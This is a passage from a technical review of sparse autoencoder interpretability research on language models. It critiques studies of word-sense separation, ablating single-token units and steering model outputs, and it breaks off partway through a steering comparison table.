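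The standard SAE in these experiments encodes layer 4 with a ReLU rule and 24,576 units. Minegishi and colleagues varied the number of units at two layers and measured accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Units | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

Accuracy improves with dictionary size, and the researchers conclude that it levels off at about 49,000 units. This fits layer 4 better than layer 6, where accuracy was still rising. Even the best SAE got a third of the pairs wrong. Sparsity seems to help, since an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty scored lower on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

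### The score for always answering "same"

Minegishi and colleagues also compared rules for choosing which units are active. ReLU had the highest F1, JumpReLU the second highest and TopK the lowest. They conclude that rules designed for a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 don't necessarily separate meanings better.

But F1 is a poor basis for this ranking because it gives no direct credit for true negatives. Suppose an SAE had one top unit for each word and never changed it. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5, since half the pairs do have the same meaning. Its F1 would be

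2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

This SAE has no information about word senses, so its score of 0.67 is the baseline. The results below are for layer 4. Accuracy is calculated from precision and recall, and precision for ReLU and for TopK with k = 192 is calculated from F1 and recall.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| ReLU | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 72% |
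| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 50% |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 67% |
| TopK, k = 192 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 96 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 54% |

The JumpReLU SAE had the same top unit in nearly every pair, whether or not the word's meaning differed. The TopK SAE with k = 384 had different top units for about 73% of the different-meaning pairs, but its F1 was slightly lower. Ranking by F1 therefore places the JumpReLU SAE higher, even though it rarely separates two senses.

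ReLU is the only rule that clearly beats the baseline on F1, and it also has the highest accuracy. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the table implies an accuracy of 72%, while the comparison of dictionary widths gives 65.9% for what appears to be the same SAE. TopK's result with k at 384 is also fragile, since the same calculation for layer 6 gives an accuracy of only 52%.

These SAEs also have unusually dense codes. The ReLU SAE had 531 active units per token and the JumpReLU SAEs had between 729 and 831, while GPT-2 small's hidden states have only 768 entries. The TopK SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use 50 or 100. The ranking may not hold for SAEs as sparse as those researchers normally use.

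### Depth and attention

Specificity has the opposite weakness to recall. Minegishi and colleagues calculated that if an SAE chose its top unit at random from the whole dictionary, the two sentences would almost never share a top unit, so specificity would be close to 1 and recall close to 0. They therefore warn against interpreting specificity alone.

They nevertheless infer that deeper layers of GPT-2 distinguish senses better, because specificity rose from about layer 6 onwards even as reconstruction error and L0 got worse. The accuracy figures cover only layers 4 and 6 and don't show this improvement. With 24,576 units, accuracy was slightly lower at layer 6.

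They also trained SAEs on the outputs of layer 4's attention and MLP blocks. Specificity was much higher for attention than for the MLP block or the hidden state, but F1 was lower. The top unit for attention evidently changes more often even when the meaning stays the same. One would expect this from a component that brings in information from neighbouring words, because its output changes with the context even when the sense does not.

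### What the top unit can miss

To check that top units reflect meaning, Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to a few of them. In their best example, the word "space", the top unit in the sentence about astronauts promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top unit in the sentence about teeth promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

The other two examples are less convincing. In "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded", "ball" means a dance, but the top unit promotes "oons", "istics" and "park", which look like endings for "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". In a sentence about a ball rolling into a pocket, the top unit promotes "handler" and "player". PS-Eval counts the pair as a success because the units differ, although nothing in the first list concerns dancing. For "save", the researchers interpret one unit as saving computer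 data because it promotes "Cache", but the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer.

The opposite error can occur when the strongest unit records the word itself and weaker ones record its sense. Suppose the codes for "space" are:

| Unit | Outer space | Gap between teeth |
|---|---|---|
| The token "space" | 10 | 10 |
| Astronomy | 6 | 0 |
| Gaps | 0 | 6 |

The top unit is the same, so PS-Eval would count this as a failure, even though the code separates the senses perfectly. Near ties are also a problem. If two units have the values 5.1 and 5.0 in one sentence and 5.0 and 5.1 in another, the top unit changes even though the codes are almost identical.

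Real codes can look like this. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines an occurrence of "growing" from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, chosen because few units were active. Of the four active units, the top two recorded that the word was the "-ing" form of "grow". Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens have their own units, which also suggests that the unit for a word's identity will often have the largest coefficient.

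Comparing whole codes would avoid both errors. The cosine similarity is 0.74 for the two uses of "space" in the table and almost exactly 1 for the near tie. Minegishi and colleagues compared whole codes in one experiment and found that different-meaning pairs were farther apart in the SAE's code than in GPT-2's hidden states. But sparse codes might exaggerate every difference between two contexts, and the researchers did not check this by measuring same-meaning pairs. They recommend that future work use a measure based on more than the top unit.

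Some apparent errors may come from the labels. WiC counts an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same meaning. An SAE with one unit for clearings and another for narrow gaps would get this pair wrong, although the distinction is reasonable.

### Training text and choice of words

By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on sentences from WiC. Training ran for 200,000 steps with batches of 8,192, so the SAEs must have processed these short examples many times. If the training text included the test sentences, some units could have become specific to a single sentence, which would make pairs look different regardless of meaning.

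The researchers also trained SAEs on RedPajama, a general text corpus. These SAEs had higher recall and lower precision than the default SAEs at all three dictionary sizes they compared. In-domain training therefore affects the balance between precision and recall, and the default SAEs' scores may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text.

Public SAEs, which other researchers trained on general text, give a better idea of this:

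| Public SAE | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 52% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The GPT-2 SAE did about as well as those trained on WiC, so above-chance results don't depend on in-domain training. With 1,112 pairs, random guessing would typically score within about 1.5 percentage points of 50%, so the other two SAEs are hard to tell from chance. For Gemma, this shows only that the top unit at one layer doesn't distinguish the senses. A weaker unit or an earlier layer might.

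Restricting the test to single-token words makes it simpler, since each occurrence has only one hidden state to encode. It also excludes most rare words and names, for which a failure could just mean that the model had not yet combined the word's tokens at the chosen layer.

### Using all the active units

Researchers used whole sparse codes to identify word senses before SAEs became common. In *Sparsity makes sense*, Berend (2020) applied them to word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which of a word's listed meanings fits a sentence. Berend learned a dictionary for word vectors in context, then used text with labelled senses to find which units are active unusually often for each sense. The method assigns a new occurrence of a word to the sense that best matches its active units.

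A follow-up, *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023), tested sparse codes on 17 target languages without training on labelled senses in those languages. The average F-score rose from 62.0 to 68.5. The new system also used a separate language model for each language and a learned mapping between their vectors, so sparsity accounts for only part of the gain.

This approach is less strict than PS-Eval. One unit might respond to astronomy and another to any noun after "outer", and together they could identify a sense that neither represents alone. Good results show that the active units together contain information about sense, but they don't justify labelling any single unit with that sense.

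### Slang and literal meanings in Gemma

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) ran a related test on a larger model, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. "Fire", for example, appears in a sentence about a historic fire in London and in "That movie was straight fire." GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentences with a precision of at least 0.92 in each language.

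The researchers encoded every token of each target word with public SAEs of about 131,000 units at layers 9 and 20. For each unit, they calculated

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

A unit that fires on 60% of slang tokens and 10% of literal ones has a Δ of 0.5. Each unit was also treated as a classifier that labels a token as slang whenever the unit is active.

No single unit separated the two meanings well. When unit 93521 at layer 20 fired, the token was slang 96.6% of the time, compared with a base rate of 41%, but the unit fired on only 24% of slang tokens. Other units fired on more than 85% of slang tokens but also on many literal ones. The information was spread over many units, which is another reason to doubt tests that use only the strongest one.

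Nine units at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were among the 100 with the highest Δ in each of the three languages. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 units and never exceeded 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The argument that word identity can't explain the results, because every target word occurs with both meanings, holds only if the proportions are similar across words. Suppose "fire" has 90 slang uses and 10 literal ones, while "wet" has 10 slang uses and 90 literal ones. A unit that is active on every use of "fire" and never on "wet" has a Δ of 0.8, although it ignores meaning. Shuffling labels separately for each word would rule this problem out, but shuffling them across a whole language doesn't, because it breaks the link between word and label. The overlap between languages is stronger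 evidence, since a unit for one English word is less likely to be active on Russian and Hebrew slang. Translations of the same word could still produce some overlap, and the Hebrew set also includes the word for "fire".

Splitting words into tokens also complicates the results. Hebrew and Russian target words averaged nearly two tokens per slang use, and each token counted separately. A word's first token may not carry the word's meaning, so counting it could make a good unit look unreliable.

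To train SAEs that separate senses more cleanly, *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty on units that could be decomposed into others. In an SAE with 65,536 units on layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty split two senses of "cookies" that had been combined. It also gave a rare sense of "flash" its own unit, which had the highest fuzzing score in the Gemma analysis. These are selected examples from an SAE trained on only 75 million tokens, and label scores clearly improved in only one of six settings. The paper calls its Gemma results directional.

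### The same word in different roles

Word senses are hard to score because people disagree about where one ends and another begins. Grammatical roles have clearer boundaries. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with five verbs and 77 occupations that could be subjects or objects. An SAE unit could represent a word in a particular role, such as "actor" as subject.

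Ordinary TopK SAEs and supervised SAEs were trained on sentence embeddings from three models and on the hidden states at the final full stop in three language models. The supervised SAEs used a loss that ties units to the known pairs. Other SAEs were constructed from a formula.

The formula assumes that the model combines word and role by multiplying every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. For example, let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). "Actor" as subject becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and "chef" as object becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The whole sentence is their sum, leaving out the verb:

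- The actor sees the chef: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- The chef sees the actor: (0, 1, 1, 0)

Adding the word vectors alone would give (1, 1) for both. With roles included, a unit for "actor" as subject needs only the first entry. Zhang and McCoy learned vectors for the words and roles, and a linear map from these products to the real model's vectors. The fit explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models and more than 60% in the language models. They could then calculate encoder weights for every word-role pair without training an SAE.

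They measured a unit's quality as the probability that it is more active on a sentence with its word-role pair than on one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | TopK | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
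| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The high scores are weak evidence that units separate roles. A unit that fires equally on every sentence with "actor", whether as subject or object, would still score about 99%. It would fire on every sentence with "actor" as subject and on only about one in 77 of the other sentences, those with "actor" as object. A better test would use only sentences that contain "actor", half with it as subject and half with it as object.

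Other results show that the hidden states encode which word has which role. Simple classifiers identified the subject and object separately with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the hidden states contained only an unordered set of words. The TopK SAEs were trained without information about the pairs, and their lower scores show that an SAE can reconstruct these vectors well without giving each pair its own unit. For ModernBERT, the TopK SAE explained 98% of the variance, but its quality was only 72.5%.

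If the formula is right, an SAE could have separate units for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object, and a list of those units would not show that both contain the same word vector. The evidence comes from one sentence pattern with a small vocabulary, so it is unclear how far this structure extends to ordinary text.

### Models with built-in sense vectors

With the models discussed so far, researchers have to look for senses in a hidden state after training. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces a model that gives each vocabulary item a fixed set of vectors, usually 16, called sense vectors. The vectors for "science", for example, are the same in every sentence, and only their weights depend on context.

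At position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens it has read:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight, which can't be negative. For each sense number, the weights add up to one over all positions. An ordinary Transformer calculates the weights from the whole preceding text. The output matrix then turns oᵢ into logits, so the logit of token t is

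Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ (uₜ · C(xⱼ)ₗ)

where uₜ is the output row for t. The part in parentheses depends only on the token, the sense number and t. It can therefore be calculated once and applies in every context. If a sense vector of "science" has a dot product of 3 with "settled", it adds 1.5 to that token's logit at a weight of 0.5, and 0.3 at a weight of 0.1.

A sense vector's contribution can be read exactly in a Backpack because the model applies the output matrix directly to the weighted sum of sense vectors. In an ordinary model, the logit lens gives only a unit's direct effect.

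The tokens that some sense vectors promote most show what they have learned:

| Word | Sense number | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| science | 3 | fiction, literacy, denial |
| science | 8 | experiments, clones, rats |
| science | 10 | settled, settle |
| interest | 3 | rate, groups, waivers |
| build | 14 | bridges, wall, rapport |
| Apple | 7 | macOS, iCloud, Siri |

These senses are mostly predictive roles rather than dictionary meanings. Sense 3 usually promotes tokens that could come next, such as "fiction" after "science". For "interest", it promotes both "rate" and "groups", although an interest rate and an interest group use different meanings of the word. Sense 14 promotes typical objects of a verb, so for "build" it promotes both physical walls and personal rapport. Hewitt and colleagues state that their sense vectors don't match traditional word senses.

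The model is trained to predict the next token, and a vector that promotes likely continuations can help with several meanings of a word at once. A vector therefore need not correspond to a single sense. Using more vectors per word did improve predictions in a shorter training run of a medium-sized model, where perplexity fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

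The vectors also contain a good deal of information about meaning. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings. On SimVerb-3500, a set of verb pairs, sense 14 alone had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.37 for word embeddings from the much larger GPT-J-6B. So a vector can capture similarities in meaning between different words without separating the meanings of any one word.

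A Backpack doesn't limit how many vectors contribute to a prediction, so it is not a sparse code in the usual sense. With 16 vectors for each of 512 tokens, a prediction can draw on 8,192 vectors. The weights on these vectors are also as hard to explain as anything else a Transformer computes. A reader can see exactly how sense 10 of "science" affects "settled", but not why the model gave that sense a high weight in a particular sentence.

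The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belonged to the Transformer that sets the weights. The Backpack predicted web text about as well as an ordinary 124-million-parameter Transformer, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2. It did better on LAMBADA, which tests long-range prediction (37.5% against 34.9%), and worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether the design works at larger scales.

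Since the vectors are fixed, a researcher can edit one and know how the edit will change its contribution everywhere. For many occupations, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 promotes gendered pronouns. Hewitt and colleagues used simple prompts containing one occupation, compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after each prompt, and divided the larger by the smaller. Removing sense 10 from the occupation lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each occupation lowered it to 2.16. In the ordinary Transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from the occupation's embedding lowered the average ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

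## What changes when a word's unit is removed or amplified

In a Backpack, a researcher can calculate in advance how removing a sense vector will change the logits. This is rarely possible for an SAE unit in an ordinary model, because later layers can amplify the unit's contribution, leave it unused, or compensate for its removal. Researchers therefore change the unit's activation while the model runs and compare the predictions with and without the change.

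### Ablation as arithmetic

An ablation replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h − av

where a is the unit's activation on the token and v is its direction. Suppose h is (3, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and a is 2. Then h′ is (1.8, −0.6). If this is the last layer and the output row for "bank" is (1, 2), the logit of "bank" falls from 5 to 0.6. At an earlier layer, the researcher runs the remaining layers on h′ and records the change in the final logit.

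This intervention changes less than splicing does, because it leaves in place the other units and whatever part of h the SAE failed to reconstruct. That part may also contain information about the word. Models with built-in layers don't pass on such a remainder, since those layers pass on only the code.

Almost any change to a hidden state moves the logits a little, so the drop from removing a unit needs to be compared with the drops from removing other units. Cho and colleagues compared each unit for a word with randomly chosen units from the same SAE whose strength when active was within a factor of two of that unit's.

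### Which units count as units for a word

Cho and colleagues' study covers 3.9 million units in six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The SAEs belong to three families. The first is GemmaScope, Google's JumpReLU SAEs, and the study groups the older RES-JB SAEs for GPT-2 with it. The second is LlamaScope, whose SAEs use TopK in training and JumpReLU afterwards. The third uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active units over a batch of tokens instead of on each token.

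To count single-token units, the researchers looked at the 20 tokens that activate each unit most and applied three criteria:

1. The highest activation exceeds the second highest by at least 30% of its own value.
2. At least 60% of the 20 places go to one word and its variants, such as "comment" and "comments".
3. The top token is a complete word, not a fragment.

In GPT-2 small, 364 units met all the criteria. Dropping the complete-word criterion would have raised the count to 4,227, and also loosening the thresholds slightly would have raised it to 7,171. The choice of criteria therefore explains much of why the count is so far below Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates.

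Cho and colleagues also calculated their published figure of 1.48% by dividing the 364 units they counted across all 12 layers by the 24,576 units of a single layer. As a share of all 294,912 units, 364 is only 0.12%. Of those 364 units, 331 are in layer 0 and only one is in layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm found many units tied to tokens.

For the ablations, the researchers selected units differently, because converting LlamaScope from TopK to JumpReLU had changed its activations so much that almost none of its units met the earlier criteria. They compared each unit's direction with every row of the embedding table. A unit qualified if its cosine similarity with the closest token was above 0.2 and the gap between that similarity and the second-highest was among the largest 1% in its layer.

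This method can select at most 1% of a layer's units. Cho and colleagues report that the type of SAE hardly affects how common single-token units are in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, since these made up between 0.92% and 0.99% of units in six of the eight SAEs they compared at one width. But those figures are so close to the 1% limit that they mostly reflect the selection rule.

### Reliable drops, mostly small

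Cho and colleagues ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. They averaged each unit's effect over all positions where it was active. For each layer, they then tested whether the logit of the unit's token fell further than with the control units. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that it did in 178 of 208 layers. They also tested one layer of GPT-2, with the same result.

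| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the token's logit | Units whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
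| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

The median drops are tiny in every case except Llama. If the other logits stay the same, a change of Δ in one logit multiplies that token's odds by e^Δ. Removing the median unit therefore lowers the odds of its token by about 0.2% in Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope and by about 31% in Llama.

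Some units matter far more than the median. Removing a unit changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of units for digits and numbers, 38% of those for function words such as "the", and only 13% each of those for content nouns and proper nouns. By this measure, removing a unit for an ordinary noun or a name usually has little effect.

The controls may also have made the test easier to pass. Their median effect was close to zero, but Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token unit was active. A randomly chosen unit is inactive on most tokens, so many controls may have had little or no activation to remove. Other units active on the same word would have been a harder comparison.

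The test can miss a unit's effect because it measures the logit of the word that activates the unit. When a unit fires because the current token is "bank", the model's logits score candidates for the next token. The test therefore measures the score for a second "bank", which is seldom a likely next word. Removing the unit could ruin the prediction of "account" without changing the score for "bank".

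The measure makes more sense for a unit that fires just before its word. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope and BatchTopK each have a unit whose direction matches "al". The GemmaScope unit is automatically labeled "et", so it apparently fires on "et" and promotes "al". Removing it lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK unit lowered it by 2.72, which divides the token's odds by 15.

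The model, the layer and the word are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each SAE divides up the hidden state. Experiments on layer 1 of the same model are consistent with this. Removing a single-token unit lowered the logit by an average of 0.036 in TopK SAEs limited to 100 active units, and by 0.152 in those limited to 25. When fewer units reconstruct a hidden state, each can hold more of the information about the word. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

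### Early and late removals

In the Gemma models, removing a word's unit at a later layer has a larger effect on the final logit. With GemmaScope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop is 0.020 for removals in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 for those in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each layer after the removal to measure how much the token's score had changed there. Early removals changed the scores in subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as late removals did. Cho and colleagues conclude that early units provide information that many later layers build on, while late units act directly on the output.

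The second half of this conclusion is well supported in Gemma, but the first half partly depends on summing the disturbance over all later layers. In a model with 26 layers, a unit in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, compared with two or three for a unit in the last quarter. If every later layer were disturbed equally, the total disturbance would be about nine times as large for early units as for late ones. Only one of the four Gemma comparisons that Cho and colleagues report exceeds that ratio.

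Llama doesn't follow the Gemma pattern. Its largest average drop, 1.83, is at layer 1. The drop is between 0.4 and 1 at most of the middle layers and only 0.11 at layer 30. One likely reason is that Llama, unlike Gemma, has separate embedding and output matrices, so a late unit whose direction resembles a token's embedding doesn't necessarily promote that token.

### What the rank measure shows

The last column of the table shows what Cho and colleagues call recovery. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state before and after the removal and checked whether the token's rank in the vocabulary stayed within twice its earlier value. A token that fell from rank 100 to 180 would pass, but one that fell to 250 would not. Almost all LlamaScope units passed, compared with about two thirds in most of the Gemma conditions. Cho and colleagues therefore describe LlamaScope units as redundant, meaning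 that other units supply the same information.

The researchers measured "recovery" at the ablated layer itself, before any later layer had run, so it shows only how much the unit contributed to the token's rank at that point. Despite the name, it is not evidence that the model repaired the damage. In Llama, a unit can match the embedding of "bank" without matching the word's output row. Removing that unit would then leave the rank unchanged, whether or not any other unit encoded the word.

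Redundancy also doesn't explain Llama's final logits well. The configuration with the highest recovery has by far the largest median drop, so later layers evidently use something the ablation removes. The logit lens at the ablated layer can't detect this.

The results also can't separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model. The table has LlamaScope SAEs only for Llama and the DeepSeek model, although the abstract contrasts the families "on the same base model". The comparisons within one model are between GemmaScope and BatchTopK. In 627 pairs of units matched by token, 65.6% of GemmaScope units and 67.5% of BatchTopK units passed the rank test, a difference well within chance. Gemma 3 1B with GemmaScope, at 91%, is closer to the LlamaScope figures than to the other Gemma ones. The training recipe may make LlamaScope units redundant, but these data don't establish that.

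### Does the selection guarantee the drop?

Cho and colleagues chose the units for their ablations because the units' directions resemble a token's embedding. In Gemma, that embedding is also the token's output row u. Leaving out rescaling and the response of later layers, removing the unit changes the token's logit by

−a ‖u‖ cos(u, v)

Removing a unit with an activation of 4, an output row of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 lowers the word's logit by 2.4. Removing a random direction hardly changes the logit because its cosine is near zero. Near the end of Gemma, the drop therefore follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the units.

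The researchers anticipated this objection and looked for control units that resembled the token's embedding just as closely but did not qualify as single-token units. Such controls are rare. In Gemma 2 2B, the median unit had between zero and two such controls in the entire dictionary with a cosine within 0.02 of its own, and in Llama it had none. When a unit had fewer than five, they used the five closest units.

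| SAE family and layer | Single-token units, average change | Closest controls, average change |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaScope, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| GemmaScope, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| GemmaScope, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| GemmaScope, layer 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| GemmaScope, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| LlamaScope, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| LlamaScope, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
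| LlamaScope, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| LlamaScope, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The single-token units had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine cases. But the controls resembled the embedding much less, with cosines typically 0.18 lower in Gemma and 0.51 lower in Llama. Even so, the Llama controls produced between 35% and 69% of the drop, and they might have produced more if they had matched more closely.

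The best evidence against the objection comes from the 315 Gemma controls that did match within 0.02. Their median effect was almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token units, and the difference was significant in four of five layers. Across all the Gemma controls, those that resembled the embedding more closely did not tend to show a larger drop. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain the Gemma result. There are no matched controls for Llama, where the effect is largest.

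Any ablation can overstate a unit's role. Subtracting the unit for "bank" at an early layer may leave a hidden state with its usual context but no clear word, which ordinary text might never produce. Later layers could respond to such a state in ways that don't reflect how they normally work, which would inflate the measured drop.

The model may also have backup units that take over when a word's usual unit is removed. Researchers had earlier found attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, in a circuit that copies a name to the output. If units behave the same way, the model might predict almost as well without a unit it normally relies on, so a small drop in prediction quality would understate the unit's role.

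### Swapping one name for another

Replacing one word's unit with another's avoids the first problem, because the resulting state resembles one a real sentence would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made such replacements in the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The answer depends on which name occurs once, which occurs twice and which comes first.

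A dictionary was first built with supervision, using prompts for which three facts were known, including the recipient. The unit for "Mary" as recipient is the average of an attention head's vectors over all prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. If the overall average is (1, 1) and the average for Mary is (3, 1), her unit is (2, 0). If the unit for "Anna" is (0, 3), one can change the recipient from Mary to Anna by subtracting (2, 0) from the head's vector and adding (0, 3).

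The circuit has several groups of heads with different functions, and Makelov and colleagues edited a whole group at a time. They tested each edit by comparing the model's next-word prediction with the one it made when given the vectors from a real prompt about Anna. An earlier version of the paper, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda released in 2024 under the same title, reports that the predictions agreed more than 80% of the time at every place they edited. Edits to the repeated name are weak evidence because the predictions often agreed even without an edit. The agreement after edits to the recipient's name shows that the model uses these directions to decide which name to write.

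An SAE has to find such directions without being given the names. The researchers let an algorithm remove or add a limited number of SAE units, choosing those that brought the vector closest to the one from the real prompt. They also measured how much of the original vector each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE could succeed by having one unit for every combination of names and positions. Swapping a single unit would replace everything at once, even though the SAE had not separated the name from the rest.

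When at most two units could be changed, basic ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which decide whether a unit is active separately from how strongly. Both came closer when the algorithm could pick any active units than when it could pick only those that best matched the name in question. In that harder condition, a unit's label had to predict its effect.

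All of these SAEs were trained only on prompts of this one type. SAEs trained on general web text, which researchers normally use, did worse. In the 2024 version, they often required changing 32 or more units to produce a noticeable effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions were frozen at random values. A model can therefore have a precise, usable direction for a name that a general-purpose SAE spreads over dozens of units.

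The 2024 version also describes a name that the model uses but the SAE misses. One attention head uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either changed the gap between the two names' logits by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found clear units for many recipients and few for repeated names. The recipient's vectors are slightly longer at this point, and in artificial data a small difference in length was enough to cause the same failure.

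### Detecting a word and promoting it

Amplification uses the same arithmetic as ablation. To set a unit's activation to a chosen value α, one replaces h with

h′ = h + (α − a)v

Setting α to zero removes the unit, and a large α amplifies it. Researchers call this steering when they use it to control what a model writes. For example, Templeton and colleagues amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude 3 Sonnet kept mentioning the bridge.

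Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the effect of amplifying a unit depends on whether it detects a word or promotes it. They gave each unit two scores, using the top 20 tokens in its logit-lens list. The input score is the fraction of the unit's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the unit after the neutral opening "In my experience," and recorded the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, reduced slightly if its rank was low.

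Unit 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately didn't make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Unit 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it by the right amount made the model describe a girl with "her hair a mess", and amplifying it further made the model repeat "hair".

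Arad and colleagues count the first unit as a failure because amplifying it produces "school" rather than its own word, "primary". But "school" is a likely next word after "primary", so later layers seem to have used the unit as a sign that "primary" had just appeared. This is evidence that the model can use the unit as information about its input. Similarly, amplifying a unit for "contact" produced "lenses", and amplifying one for "entered" produced "into". An ablation test that tracks only the logit of "primary" would not detect this role.

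In a random sample of 100 units per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores were high in the last third. Units in between tended to score low on both, and few units in any layer scored high on both. This fits the "et al." example and Cho and colleagues' finding that removing units in late layers has the largest direct effects.

Filtering by output score made steering more effective. The researchers had the models continue 50 openings by up to 20 tokens each and counted how many tokens from the unit's list appeared. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per continuation to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only units with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping only units from late layers gave about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond depth. However, some relation between the output score and this count is to be expected,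 because both depend on the same list of tokens.

### Steering against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent test in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of GemmaScope units at each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

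The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the final score is also zero, as it is for a model that only repeats "hair".

The simplest alternative to an SAE was the difference in means. This method averages the hidden states for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and adds the difference to the model's hidden states as it writes. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts of each kind. They also tried prompting the model to include the concept, and trained several small modifications to the model for each concept. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns a single direction that both detects and promotes the concept. LoRA adjusts the model's weights using a small number of extra parameters.

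Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on the 9B model with and without their filter. The first five rows below are Wu and colleagues' results, and the last two are from the repeat:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
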